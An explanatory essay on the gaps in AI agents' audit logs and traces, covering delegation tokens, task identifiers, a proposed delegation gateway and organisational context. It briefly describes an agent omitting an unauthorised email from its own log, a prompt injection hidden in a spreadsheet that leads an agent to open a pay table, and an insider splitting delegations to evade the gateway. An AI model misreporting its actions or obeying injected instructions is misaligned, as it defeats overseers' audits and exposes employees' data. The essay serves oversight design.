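# What the logs of AI agents leave out: relationships, meaning, data lineage and security context

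## What an agent's log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in computer systems, such as opening files, querying databases and sending messages, with little or no human approval of individual steps. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A delegation is the principal's grant of authority for a task, and the agent may pass part of that authority to other agents. Agency is a matter of degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system as more agentic the more directly it acts in the world toward long-term goals and the less a human specifies how to reach them.

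Because nobody approves an agent's individual steps, anyone who checks its work afterwards has to rely on records. Most business software already keeps them, because companies had to check on people long before they used agents. These records usually show that an action took place, but they are much worse at capturing its context, meaning the facts outside the event that a reviewer needs to determine what the agent did and whether it was proper. A log may show that an account opened a payroll table at 9:08, but not which task this was for or what happened to the figures.

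### How an agent acts through tools

A language model only produces text, so to act it needs software that turns some of that text into operations elsewhere. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of what software does, gives an example in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model emits a structured request with an identifier, the name of a tool (get_weather) and an argument (Paris). The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, "rainy, 57°F", under the same identifier, and the model turns it into a sentence for the user. An agent repeats this cycle many times, choosing each call based on what earlier calls returned.

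Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent's first call may be a request to read a spreadsheet in the company's file store. In the simplest arrangement, the agent sends this request under the manager's own account. The file store checks whether that account may open the file, returns the contents and writes a line in its log. It can't log the manager's instruction because it receives only the request for the file.

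A reviewer also cannot check an agent's log against a fixed sequence of expected steps. A monthly payroll script makes the same calls in the same order every time, so an auditor can compare its log with the script. Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent given the same request twice may use different tools in a different order, go back after a failed step, or start other agents that nobody explicitly requested.

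### Three records of the same run

An event is one recorded action, usually with an actor, an operation, an object, a time and a result. An audit log is a system's stored list of events, kept for later review. Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema* specifies such a log. It gives every event fourteen common fields, ten of them mandatory, and each service adds its own. If the manager's spreadsheet is in SharePoint, Microsoft's file service for organisations, the most informative fields look like this (the values are invented).

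| Field | Mandatory? | What it holds | For the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreationTime | Yes | When the service generated the record | 09:02:11 |
| Operation | Yes | The name of the activity | FileAccessed |
| UserId | Yes | The account that performed it | The manager's account |
| UserType | Yes | Regular user, administrator, application and so on | Regular user |
| Workload | Yes | The service where it happened | SharePoint |
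| ClientIP | Yes | The network address of the device, or of an application calling on the user's behalf | The agent's server |
| ObjectId | No | The full path of the file | .../Q4_sales.xlsx |
| ResultStatus | No | Success, partial success or failure | Succeeded |
| AppAccessContext | No | The application that acted for the user, with session and token identifiers | The agent's name, if present |

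The last field can name the application that did the reading on the manager's behalf, so a well-configured log can distinguish the agent from the manager. It can also carry an identifier that links one user's actions across several services. But neither the common fields nor the basic SharePoint fields include the task or its purpose. If a manager gives one agent two tasks, every log line from both can show the same account name and application name. Microsoft also warns that for certain logon events, "Succeeded" means only that the web request went through, and the logon itself may have failed.

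A trace links events by cause. It is made up of spans, each of which is one piece of work with a name, a start, an end and an identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a format in which all spans in one request share a trace identifier, and each span except the first also carries its parent's identifier. From the trace of the manager's request, a reviewer can see which agent run set off a particular tool call, which the file store's log alone would not show.

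How much else the trace contains depends on settings. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require recording the type of operation and, after a failure, the type of error. They recommend recording the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are opt-in, and by default the software should record no instructions, inputs or outputs, because such content is sensitive and often large. Under those defaults, the trace would show that the agent called a file-reading tool but not which file it read. The span for the agent's run can carry a conversation identifier, which helps distinguish the two requests only if the manager opened a separate conversation for each task.

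The fullest record is the transcript, which contains the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and, where the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a transcript for test runs as the complete record of a trial. It also calls this a "trace", a term easily confused with the causal record just described. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text. A transcript records what went into and came out of the agent, which can differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a transcript ends with the agent's statement that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, which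 somebody has to check.

Different parties hold these records. Chan and colleagues explain that the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and serves it to users, can by default see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a tool's provider sees only the part that concerns its own service. So the operator of the pay system has a record involving the pay table but none involving the chat channel. The deployer could keep the whole transcript but may choose not to, out of regard for users' privacy, so the transcript may be gone before anyone has a question about it. Some cloud providers sell business customers an assurance that they won't keep logs, though when Chan and colleagues wrote, Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its no-logging terms.

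Even a single supplier may split its records between tools. The audit log for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, records how and when a user interacted with it and includes references to the files it opened, according to Microsoft's *Audit log activities*, but an investigator has to use a different tool to find the text of the user's prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected, and that deployers configure the logs and protect them from tampering. Where several agents work together across organisations, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep their logs coherent.

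### Five lines from one morning

A single invented case will serve to test each kind of missing context. One morning the sales manager gives the agent two tasks: summarise fourth-quarter sales for the team, and prepare a pay review. By a quarter past nine or so, four services have logged five events under the manager's account. Merged and sorted by time, they read:

```
09:02:11  sales.manager  files      read   Q4_sales.xlsx              ok
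09:04:37  sales.manager  customers  query  accounts                   ok
09:07:52  sales.manager  hr         read   pay_table                  ok
09:15:20  sales.manager  files      write  report.docx                ok
09:16:03  sales.manager  chat       post   report.docx -> sales-team  ok
```

On an innocent reading, the agent worked on both tasks at once. It read the sales figures and customer records, wrote the summary and posted it to the team, as the manager had asked. In between, it read the pay table for the unfinished pay review. Nothing from the pay table went into the summary.

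A troubling possibility is that the agent used data from one task in another. It may have put figures from the pay table into the report it posted to a channel that the whole sales team reads. Colleagues could then work out each other's salaries.

Every line fits both readings. A reviewer could often settle the question by opening the report, since a column of salaries is hard to miss. The source of a derived figure is harder to identify. If the report gives each region's sales per pound of staff cost, the staff cost might come from the pay table or from a budget that everyone in the team has already seen, and the number would look the same either way. The reviewer would probably learn more from a full transcript, if the deployer kept it and the reviewer is allowed to read it. The logs and the trace are weaker evidence on this point, and Mishra and Sharad offer a proof that these two alone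 are not, in general, enough to distinguish such tasks.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) describes the general problem using a hypothetical bare action log, which records that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. An overseer might need to know whether protected data left the controlled environment, whether a human could have intervened in time, whether information from a restricted source reached an open destination, or whether the agent's delegated authority was valid when it was used. Each answer depends on something outside the log. For the restricted source, the log records the read and the send but no link between them, as in the sales manager's case, where the pay table is the source and the channel is the destination. If two situations leave identical logs but call for opposite answers, the log can't determine which answer is right. The argument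 rests on constructed cases, so it shows that a bare log can fail in this way but does not measure how often real logs do.

The manager's five log lines leave out four things. They don't link any call to one of the two tasks or show on whose authority the agent made it. They don't record what the acts meant under the firm's conventions, the written or unwritten practices that its members follow and expect. A post to the sales channel, for example, may be a rough draft among colleagues at one firm and an announcement at another. The lines also omit the report's data lineage, the record of where its figures came from and what the agent did to them. Finally, they omit the security context: the permissions, policies, approvals, sensitivity labels and purpose limits in force that morning. This context would show why the manager's account could open the pay table and for what use.

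Some real logs record more than this. Microsoft's schema has a record type for opening a file that carries a sensitivity label, so a firm that labelled its pay table would have one piece of the security context in its log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) goes much further and proposes recording seven things: the instruction behind a call, the authorisation context, the tool's inputs, its outputs, the state of the delegation chain at the time, the policy decision, and links back to the origin of the information. Together these would cover relationships, data lineage and security context fairly well. None of them records what an act means inside the firm, perhaps because customs seldom exist in a form that software could attach to an event.

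### Two different problems

In writing about AI agents, "context" more often refers to the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. On a long job the early material may no longer fit, and the surrounding software drops or condenses it. An agent that loses the manager's remark that pay figures are confidential may then post them. Context missing from a log affects what a reviewer can see later, not what the agent could see while it worked, and either problem can occur without the other. The agent may have had every instruction in view and left behind only the five lines above. Or it may have lost the manager's remark while its deployer kept a transcript from which anyone can see where it went wrong.

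The other related problem is an incomplete or missing log. Sometimes the cause is a setting. According to Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API reference*, an organisation must turn on its audit log before any program can fetch data through that interface. Sometimes the agent writes the log itself and leaves things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes such a case, setting aside the possibility that the agent also records actions it never took. An agent sends three emails, with valid authority for only the first two, and omits the third from its own log. That log is now identical to the log of an agent that sent only the two permitted emails, so a sound auditor with no other evidence must answer "undecidable" in both cases.

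An auditor can find a missing entry by comparing the log with a second record kept independently. If a different team runs the mail gateway, through which all outgoing mail passes, the gateway has a record of the third email that the log omits. But that record only establishes that the agent sent the message. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes, it leaves open whether the agent had authority to send it. The manager's five lines have the same limit. Each comes from the service that carried out the action, and an auditor could confirm all five and find that no action was missing. The log would then be complete and accurate but still consistent with both the harmless morning and the leak.

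## Relationships: on whose authority each action was taken

All five log lines carry the sales manager's account name, although an agent did the work. To judge the 09:07 read of the pay table, a reviewer needs to know who made it, for whom, and under which of the manager's two requests. These are relationships of authority. (Past dealings between the people an action affects are also relationships, but they bear mainly on what the action meant.) Current standards and products can identify the agent and its principal fairly well if a firm sets them up properly. They rarely identify the request, and Mishra and Sharad's proof concerns this gap.

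### Acting as the manager or for the manager

When software opens a file on someone's behalf, it usually presents an access token, a short-lived pass from the firm's authorization server. The service holding the file checks the token to decide whether to allow the request. If the token doesn't identify the agent, the service may have no other way to detect that an agent was involved.

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth, a common framework for letting applications access a user's data, so that a program can exchange one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives the manager's rights within defined limits, and the service can't tell it apart from the manager. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that the agent represents the manager.

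In the token, the difference is a single field called "act", for actor. The standard gives an example of each kind. Adapted to the manager's agent, and without the issuer and expiry time, they look like this:

```
Impersonation
{
  "aud":   "hr.firm.example",
  "sub":   "sales.manager@firm.example",
  "scope": "pay_table.read"
}

Delegation
{
  "aud":   "hr.firm.example",
  "sub":   "sales.manager@firm.example",
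  "scope": "pay_table.read",
  "act":   { "sub": "office-agent@firm.example" }
}
```

Here "aud" is the service that should accept the token, "sub" is the person whose rights it carries, and "scope" is what it permits. The HR system can log only the manager from the impersonation token. The delegation token also identifies the actor, so the HR system can log both the manager and the actor if its software copies the actor into the log. The standard covers how programs request and receive tokens, but logging is up to each service.

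A firm can follow the standard and still have logs that show only the manager. To obtain a delegation token, the agent must submit its own token along with the manager's. If it submits only the manager's, the result can only be impersonation. Even when it submits both, the authorization server decides whether the token it issues names the agent. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* says the resulting log appears to show that "user X did Y" when an agent did it. Auth0 sells software meant to fix this, but the problem follows from the definition of impersonation.

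Software between the agent and the service can make it even harder to tell who made a request. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which a small server passes the agent's requests on to a service such as the pay system. Some servers accept a token meant for another service and forward it unchanged, which is called token passthrough. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), such a server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the service's log may show the requests as coming from a different source and identity. The protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still forbids passthrough and requires servers to check that each token is meant for them.

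Even a correct delegation token doesn't identify the task. The "act" field only identifies the actor, and Jones and colleagues treat anything else in it, even an expiry time, as meaningless. Some of their example tokens last an hour, and the manager's five events span less than fourteen minutes, so one token for the file store could cover both the spreadsheet read at 09:02 and the report written at 09:15, even if they belonged to different tasks.

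### One email in Microsoft's logs

Real logs show the same pattern. *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a small incident that Graeber staged in May 2026 for the security company Red Canary. Entra is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. An agent sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address on behalf of Graeber's account, and he then used the logs to investigate the incident.

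The mail service's entry was better than the manager's five lines because it contained both the agent's identifier and the user's address. It also contained a token identifier, which Graeber matched with two other logs. One gave the network address the request came from, whereas the mail log had recorded one of Microsoft's addresses. The other gave the agent's name, Agent001, and its permissions. No field directly recorded that the agent was acting for a signed-in user. Graeber inferred this from two values, one marking the application as an agent and the other marking the account it acted for as an ordinary user's.

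None of these records has a field for the request that the email was meant to fulfill. They do include Graeber's consent, which he gave about twenty minutes before the email. But he consented to a template from which the firm can create agents, and an agent created from it could do anything that both its own permissions and his role allowed. An auditor could therefore establish that Agent001 had authority to send mail for Graeber without learning whether anyone had asked for this email.

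The token identifier might help with the sales manager's case if the agent obtained a new token for each task and used it only for that task. RFC 8693 does not require this, and a reviewer would need other evidence that the agent had done it.

Services add fields when there is demand. Microsoft has extended Entra's audit log with a property that marks an identity as an agent and another that links the agent to its template. These properties identify the actor more precisely but don't identify the request. A new field also has no effect until software reads it. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that customers' existing monitoring rules and alerts don't recognise the new values.

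### Chains of sub-agents

Suppose the manager's office agent passes the pay review to a specialised payroll agent, which then queries the pay table. RFC 8693 can represent this by placing one "act" field inside another, with the current actor outermost:

```
"sub": "sales.manager@firm.example",
"act": { "sub": "payroll-agent@firm.example",
         "act": { "sub": "office-agent@firm.example" } }
```

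Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors, listed in the inner field, are "informational only". Under this rule, the HR system may not refuse the query on the grounds that it came through the office agent. A reviewer may still use the chain afterwards, but only if the authorization server recorded it in the token and the service copied it into its log.

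The standard doesn't bind the tokens in a chain tightly either. Each exchange is a one-time event, so if the manager withdraws the office agent's token, the payroll agent's token may remain valid unless the firm has built a way to pass the withdrawal on.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe a more basic gap in the standard, which permits nested actors but has no common rules for building, extending, preserving or checking a chain, so each firm has to invent its own. They propose a workflow identifier called "acti", which the first token carries and every later token in the workflow preserves. In the simpler version, services trust the authorization server's account of the chain. In the stronger one, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, which an auditor can check later.

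The proposal lets firms hide some or all of the earlier actors from the services they call. This may help confidentiality, but a reviewer who has only the last service's log will see less of the chain. Each token also records only one path. If the office agent starts three sub-agents at once, their tokens show three separate paths, and the auditor has to reconstruct the tree. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and has no official standing yet. McGuinness (2026) similarly finds in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors or classify them by type.

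### Why the logs can't sort actions by request

Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a Cisco company that makes log-analysis software. In their paper, they ask whether a reviewer could tell from ordinary records alone which request led to each action.

Let E be the set of recorded events, with attributes such as account and time, and let a causal graph link them as a trace does. Let D be the set of delegations, which don't depend on any one run or trace. Let R be the relation that pairs each delegation with the events the agent performed under it. In the manager's case, R pairs the opening of the pay table with the delegation for either the pay review or the sales summary, but ordinary records don't contain R.

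Their Proposition 2.1 states that if the attributes don't encode which delegation an event belongs to, there are always two different relations, R and R′, that fit exactly the same events, attributes and causal graph. No method can identify the true relation from those records alone.

The proof takes two delegations, d1 and d2, and at least two events. It assigns some of the events, but not all, to d1 and the rest to d2, then divides them a different way. Logging keeps the events, their attributes and their causal links but discards the assignment, so both assignments leave identical records. The conclusion is nearly contained in the assumption, since a log with no information about delegations can't reveal them. The result is useful because it holds even when the log includes the causal graph, so a firm can't solve the problem by tracing its agents more thoroughly.

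The paper illustrates the proposition with six events from a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a document site (Confluence):

```
e1  Drive       read   r1  trace A
e2  Slack       read   r2  trace B
e3  Drive       read   r3  trace A
e4  Confluence  read   r4  trace B
e5  Slack       post   r5  trace B
e6  Drive       write  r6  trace A
```

Mishra and Sharad offer two ways to assign these, but the two are the same. In the first, d1 covers everything in trace A and d2 covers the rest, and in the second, d1 covers everything in Drive and d2 covers the rest. Trace A and Drive both consist of e1, e3 and e6, so the example as printed doesn't give two different assignments that fit the same log. The example would work if the second assignment instead had d1 cover only the two Drive reads and the agent write the file at e6 under d2, because the six lines would look exactly the same.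 The general proof doesn't rely on this example, so the mistake doesn't affect the proposition.

The manager's morning has five events and two requests. Each event could belong to either request, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, or 30 if each request accounts for at least one event. The log is consistent with all 30. The agent opened the pay table for the pay review in 15 of them and for the sales summary in the other 15.

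A reviewer wouldn't treat all thirty as equally likely. The manager asked for a pay review, which needs pay data, so the 09:07 read probably belongs to that task. The proposition allows this guess, and it may usually be right. But the guess assumes that the agent opened the pay table for a proper purpose, which is what the reviewer was trying to find out. If the agent had opened the table while working on the sales summary, the log would contain the same line and the reviewer would still attribute it to the pay review.

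The proof treats every assignment as possible, but narrower permissions could rule some out. If the agent's token for the sales summary couldn't open HR data, and the HR log recorded which token the agent used, a reviewer could discard the fifteen assignments that attribute the HR read to the summary. Here, the manager's agent used the manager's full access for both tasks, so a reviewer can't discard any assignments this way.

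### What a task identifier would have to do

The proposition depends on an assumption about attributes, so it applies to the logs that services keep now but not necessarily to those they could keep. If every service recorded the delegation with each event, the proof would no longer apply. Some of the technology for this already exists. OpenTelemetry's format can carry such data between services, and Auth0 advises developers to pass one identifier for the agent's run, job or workflow through every step.

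Mishra and Sharad argue that an ordinary session or task identifier isn't enough, for three reasons. Sub-agents that run in different software produce separate sessions. An agent that retries or backtracks may open several sessions for a single delegation. And a flat identifier can't show that one grant of authority was derived from another. If the office agent works in session 17 and the payroll agent in session 52, nothing connects session 52 with the manager's request.

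How serious this is depends on how a firm creates its identifiers. An identifier created once and passed to every retry and sub-agent, as Auth0 recommends, wouldn't fragment like that, but it still wouldn't show which agent delegated authority to which.

The paper sets four requirements for records that would let a reviewer collect everything done under one delegation.

| Requirement | Audit logs today | Traces today | What goes wrong without it |
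|---|---|---|---|
| R1: every event carries a lasting delegation identifier | No | Can carry one, but don't define it | The reviewer groups events by account and time, and guesses |
| R2: authority is separate from causation | No | No | Two requests handled in one trace look like one task |
| R3: each delegation links to those made under it | No | No | The payroll agent's actions drop out of the manager's request |
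| R4: services use common terms for actions and resources | Partly | Partly | Each service needs its own search |

R2 is the least obvious. A trace groups actions by what caused them, which may not match the authority they were taken under. The agent might start two searches at once for the sales summary, producing two unconnected traces under one delegation. Or one step of its run might trigger both a sales query and a pay query, producing one trace that contains two delegations. A firm that treated each trace as a task would miscount the tasks in both cases.

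To meet the requirements, Mishra and Sharad propose a common event format and a gateway, which is software that sits between agents and their tools. When the manager makes a request, the gateway creates a delegation identifier and ties it to the manager's authenticated account and the time. It attaches that identifier to each tool call made under the request. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the gateway either keeps the identifier or creates a new one linked to it. The gateway translates each tool's operations into a few verbs, mainly read, write, share and invoke. It then writes an event with seven required fields: time, event identifier, delegation identifier, user, agent, tool and action. The event doesn't have to include prompts or file contents.

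If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as unbound. In an ordinary log, a blank field could mean either that a person acted directly or that the software failed to record the delegation.

With such a gateway, the manager's morning might look like this:

```
09:02:11  sales-summary  read   Q4_sales.xlsx
09:04:37  sales-summary  read   accounts
09:07:52  pay-review     read   pay_table
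09:15:20  sales-summary  write  report.docx
09:16:03  sales-summary  share  report.docx -> sales-team
```

The reviewer can now see which request the pay-table read belonged to. If the third line had carried the sales-summary identifier, it would have stood out. Mishra and Sharad discuss a very similar case, in which a user asks an agent only to summarise fourth-quarter sales, and the agent reads sales data, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad chat channel. They call this drift, meaning that the agent's actions spread to new kinds of resource without the agent being given new authority. Because all the events share an identifier, a simple program could flag the drift.

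But the labels on the five lines above don't rule out that the manager's agent put a figure from the pay review into the sales report. A delegation identifier shows on whose authority each action was taken, but not whether data moved from one action to another.

### What the evidence measures

The paper's appendices contain the proof, the event format, the gateway's design, an analysis of ways to evade it and some sample queries, but no measurements. The main text reports a simulation and a small test with real tool calls.

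The simulation had 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and covered three kinds of work: parallel searches across several tools, teams of agents, and repeated attempts at a task. Mishra and Sharad tried to reconstruct each delegation from ordinary records by grouping events by trace, by time, or by both combined with other clues. With parallel searches, the median delegation was scattered over 35 unconnected traces, and grouping by trace recovered only 6 per cent of its events. With repeated attempts, it was scattered over 55 traces, and grouping by trace recovered 4 per cent. For teams of agents, the median delegation stayed in a single trace and grouping by trace recovered all of it, which Mishra and Sharad attribute to how they set up the simulation.

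Other results are harder to rely on. The proposed system scores perfectly on every event that passes through the gateway, but only because the gateway has recorded the right answer, as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge. The text also disagrees with the results table on the parallel-search case. According to the text, the mixed method recovered 79 per cent of events for its worst-served delegations, but the table gives that figure for grouping by time and shows the mixed method recovering every event.

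That perfect score means little, because it measures only how many of a delegation's events a method finds. The paper gives no measure of how many unrelated events the method includes, so a method that put every event into one group would also score perfectly.

So the simulation supports a fairly narrow claim, that traces are a poor guide when one request produces many unconnected traces. We don't know how often real agents work like that. The rates were chosen for the paper, including the assumption that between 10 and 40 per cent of users have overlapping delegations, and are presented as a stress test.

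The test with real tool calls produced about 70,000 events and mainly measured overhead. The richer format added 247 bytes to each event, and the gateway added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95 per cent of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect both figures to rise in large deployments.

### What the gateway still misses

A gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so it would miss an employee or agent who used the right password to call the pay system directly. Mishra and Sharad suggest that investigators look for tools on the firm's list that produced no events during a delegation. This seems weak, because a tool the agent didn't need would also produce no events. It would be better to search the pay system's own log for reads by the agent that have no matching gateway event. A firm can also set up its network so that agents can reach their tools only through the gateway, which Mishra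 and Sharad consider the strongest arrangement.

Someone could also split a suspicious job into several delegations, none of which looks alarming by itself. In the paper's example, an insider issues ten delegations to read one sensitive document each, and an eleventh to share the results. The gateway's reliable user field would make it easier for an investigator to search everything the insider delegated within some period. But the investigator would again have to decide which events belong together by who did them and when, as with ordinary logs.

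The identifier itself may be wrong. The gateway creates identifiers so that an agent can't invent one, and a check flags any identifier that appears with more than one user. That check wouldn't catch a mix-up between the manager's two tasks, since both belong to the same user. The gateway could keep the tasks apart if each ran in its own session. But if the manager typed both requests into one chat, the gateway would probably have to rely on the agent's software to indicate which request each call served. If the agent had confused the two tasks, the record could then look orderly but link calls to the wrong task.

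Finally, a record of whose authority an action used may not show who intended it. Suppose an outsider had planted an instruction in Q4_sales.xlsx for any AI system reading the file to open the pay table too, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent obeyed while working on the sales summary, the gateway would correctly record the read of the pay table under the manager's sales request, because the agent used the authority granted for that request. But the manager never wanted the agent to open the pay table, and the record would not mention the outsider who did.

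## Meaning: organisational conventions and past dealings

At 09:16 the manager's agent posted report.docx to the sales-team channel. If the firm runs a gateway like the one Mishra and Sharad propose, and the event carries the right delegation identifier, a reviewer knows that the manager asked for the post. The reviewer still has to decide whether the post was a draft for colleagues, an announcement or a leak.

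An action's meaning is what it counts as to the people concerned. A raised hand is a bid in an auction room and a request to speak in a classroom, though a camera would record the same movement in both. Inside a firm, an action's meaning depends partly on conventions and partly on relationship history (the past dealings and understandings between the people or organisations it affects).

### Three facts about one post

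In the invented case, finance treats a quarter's figures as provisional until it closes the quarter, and it won't close the fourth quarter for another two weeks. The sales-team channel includes two employees of a partner company, a distributor that resells the firm's products. The distributor has seen draft figures every quarter for six years under an unwritten agreement that the manager's predecessor made over the phone.

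| What the reviewer knows | What the post counts as | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the log line | Sharing a report with the sales team | Nothing to look into |
| Also that the figures are provisional | Circulating numbers that may change | Fine if colleagues know it is a draft, careless if they will quote it to customers |
| Also that the distributor's staff read the channel | Giving another company unsettled results | Apparently a serious breach |
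| Also that the distributor has always seen drafts | The usual quarterly courtesy | Proper |

The log line is the same in every row. A reviewer who learned about the distributor's staff but not about the phone call would report a breach, though neither company would consider it one.

Further facts could reverse the verdict again. The understanding covers drafts of sales figures, so six years of dealings wouldn't make it acceptable for the report to include staff costs from the pay table. Or a competitor may have bought the distributor last month, and everyone in the sales team may assume that the arrangement has lapsed, although no one has said so. A reviewer who learns of the agreement therefore also needs to know who made it, what it covered and whether both sides still hold to it.

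Past dealings can also give meaning to something the agent didn't do. If the agent had held back the draft, the log would contain no entry for that, but the distributor, which plans its orders around these figures, might have taken the silence as a sign of trouble.

Provisional figures are a common source of confusion. INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion article by the data analyst Mohan Krishna Mannava, lists the difference between preliminary and final numbers among the distinctions that people in finance make instinctively and agents miss. A survey from Blue Prism, which sells automation software, found that a quarter of financial organisations largely fail when they deploy agents. Mannava blames such confusions for the failures, but the article offers no evidence that the survey measured the cause.

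### Files written for people who already know

Sociologists met this problem in paper files long before AI agents kept logs. Garfinkel's *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000) is the German edition of "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter he published in 1967. His team used the files on 661 cases to try to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. The coders were trained sociologists who were allowed to draw inferences.

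The coders still got little information from the files. They found the patient's age in 91 per cent of cases but occupation in only 39 per cent. In a tenth of the files, they could read directly whether the staff conference on admitting a patient had been planned or improvised, and in 45 per cent they found no information on this. They could fill in 20 of the 47 items about dealings between applicants and staff for at most 30 per cent of cases.

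Garfinkel concluded that the gaps arose because staff were following their clinic's own rules of good practice, and kept files for the clinic's work rather than to answer a researcher's questions. He rejected carelessness as an explanation because the same gaps appeared in clinic after clinic and persisted despite attempts at reform.

Garfinkel contrasted two kinds of record. Anyone who has learned the format can read what he calls an actuarial record, such as a record of instalment payments, and if someone leaves out a payment, the balance won't add up. A patient's folder is more like a set of remarks in a conversation, full of hints that make sense to people who already know what the talk might be about. To make sense of the folder, staff have to know the people it mentions, the people who wrote in it, how the clinic currently runs, their own shared history with patients and colleagues,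 and the clinic's procedures, including its ways of reading a folder.

Some of what the staff know never reaches the folder. In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin distinguishes nurses' administrative documents from their clinical notes. Nurses find the clinical notes more useful, but most of these notes don't become part of the patient's medical record, whereas most of the administrative documents do.

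Like the instalment record, an audit log has fixed fields and standard terms, so anyone who has read the documentation can tell that the manager's account posted a file at 09:16. The two records differ when a reviewer asks whether the post was proper. A payment missing from the instalment record leaves the balance off by the same amount, but no calculation on the five log lines would reveal that a phone call from six years ago is missing.

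A researcher could have asked the clinic staff about things they knew but left out, whereas the information missing from an agent's log was never available to the software that writes it, and may not have been available to the agent either. A well-informed reader also isn't necessarily neutral. Garfinkel thought the staff gathered papers in a folder partly so that, if anyone later questioned a case, they could present the clinic's dealings with the patient as proper. He compares the contents to mosaic stones from which a reader can assemble endlessly many pictures. The sales manager is probably the person best able to interpret the 09:16 line, but also has the strongest motive to find it ordinary.

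### What it costs to move a record

The log lines may be perfectly clear to the sales team, but they are harder to read for the firm's security department, and harder still for an outside auditor, perhaps, who has never heard of the distributor. Berg and Goorman (1999) described the same problem in health care in *The contextual nature of medical information*. They argued that information remains tied to the setting that produced it, whereas many people at the time expected that researchers and administrators could use family doctors' records as soon as someone connected the computers.

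Berg and Goorman proposed a "law of medical information": the more varied the settings in which information has to be usable, the more work it takes to disentangle it from the setting it came from. That work can succeed, but they add that somebody has to do it and that other people may get the benefit. In the sales case, the manager would have to explain the channel, the quarter's status and the distributor, and the auditor would gain most from the explanation.

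To limit this loss, archivists follow the principle of provenance. They keep the records of one body together, apart from everyone else's, and usually try to preserve the order in which that body kept them. If a letter reads "agreed, as before", a reader needs the earlier letters to know what was agreed. In *What is recorded is never simply ‘what happened’*, the archival scholar Ciaran Trace examines the theory behind this practice. Trace dates the general acceptance of provenance to a Dutch manual of 1898, and its spread in the English-speaking world to Hilary Jenkinson's manual of 1922.

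Merging the manager's logs breaks the rule. In the chat service, the 09:16 post appears below six years of earlier drafts and the distributor's replies, so a reviewer who scrolled up would soon suspect that such posts were a habit. The merged list shows the post below a file write and leaves out the earlier drafts.

Traditional archival theory also held that records are impartial because people create them in the course of their activities, not for posterity. Trace belongs to a later school that regards records as products of an organisation's norms and values. People decide what software will record in an automatic log, including which fields are mandatory, even though the log may seem to be purely a by-product because no clerk decides what to put in it.

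### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument in this literature, applied to agents, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an action was proper depends on what it counted as among the people concerned.
2. What it counted as depends partly on their conventions and past dealings.
3. People seldom record the conventions and dealings that they take for granted, and the software that logs an event has no access to them.
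4. So a reviewer who has only the log often can't tell whether the action was proper.

The conclusion holds often, but not always, because some actions look bad in almost any setting. If an agent copied the whole payroll table to a stranger's server at three in the morning, a reviewer would be alarmed even without knowing much about the firm's habits.

Trace (2016), in *Ethnomethodology*, gives a reason to believe the third premise. Ethnomethodology, the school of sociology that Garfinkel founded, studies how people make sense of everyday life together. It has found that any group treats a vast number of things as too obvious to need comment. The sales team could explain its channel better than anyone, but would be unlikely to think the channel needs explaining.

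Still, the third premise describes a habit that firms can change. In *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), who work at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argue that firms should change it. They point out that a human analyst knows whether "revenue" at a particular company already excludes returns, and when its fiscal year begins, but someone has to tell an agent. They recommend that firms define each such term once, in files that they review, test and version, and make agents work through those definitions instead of querying the underlying tables.

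They would treat rules about actions the same way. A person extracts the rule from the firm's policies in advance and writes it as a condition that software can check. For instance, a refund requires an original payment that has not yet been refunded and an amount that the user may authorise. The software checks these conditions against live data at the time of the action.

This would help a good deal with the 09:16 post. Finance could mark each quarter as open or closed, and the chat service could mark each channel that has outside members. If the log recorded both marks with the post, a reviewer would learn two of the three missing facts from that entry.

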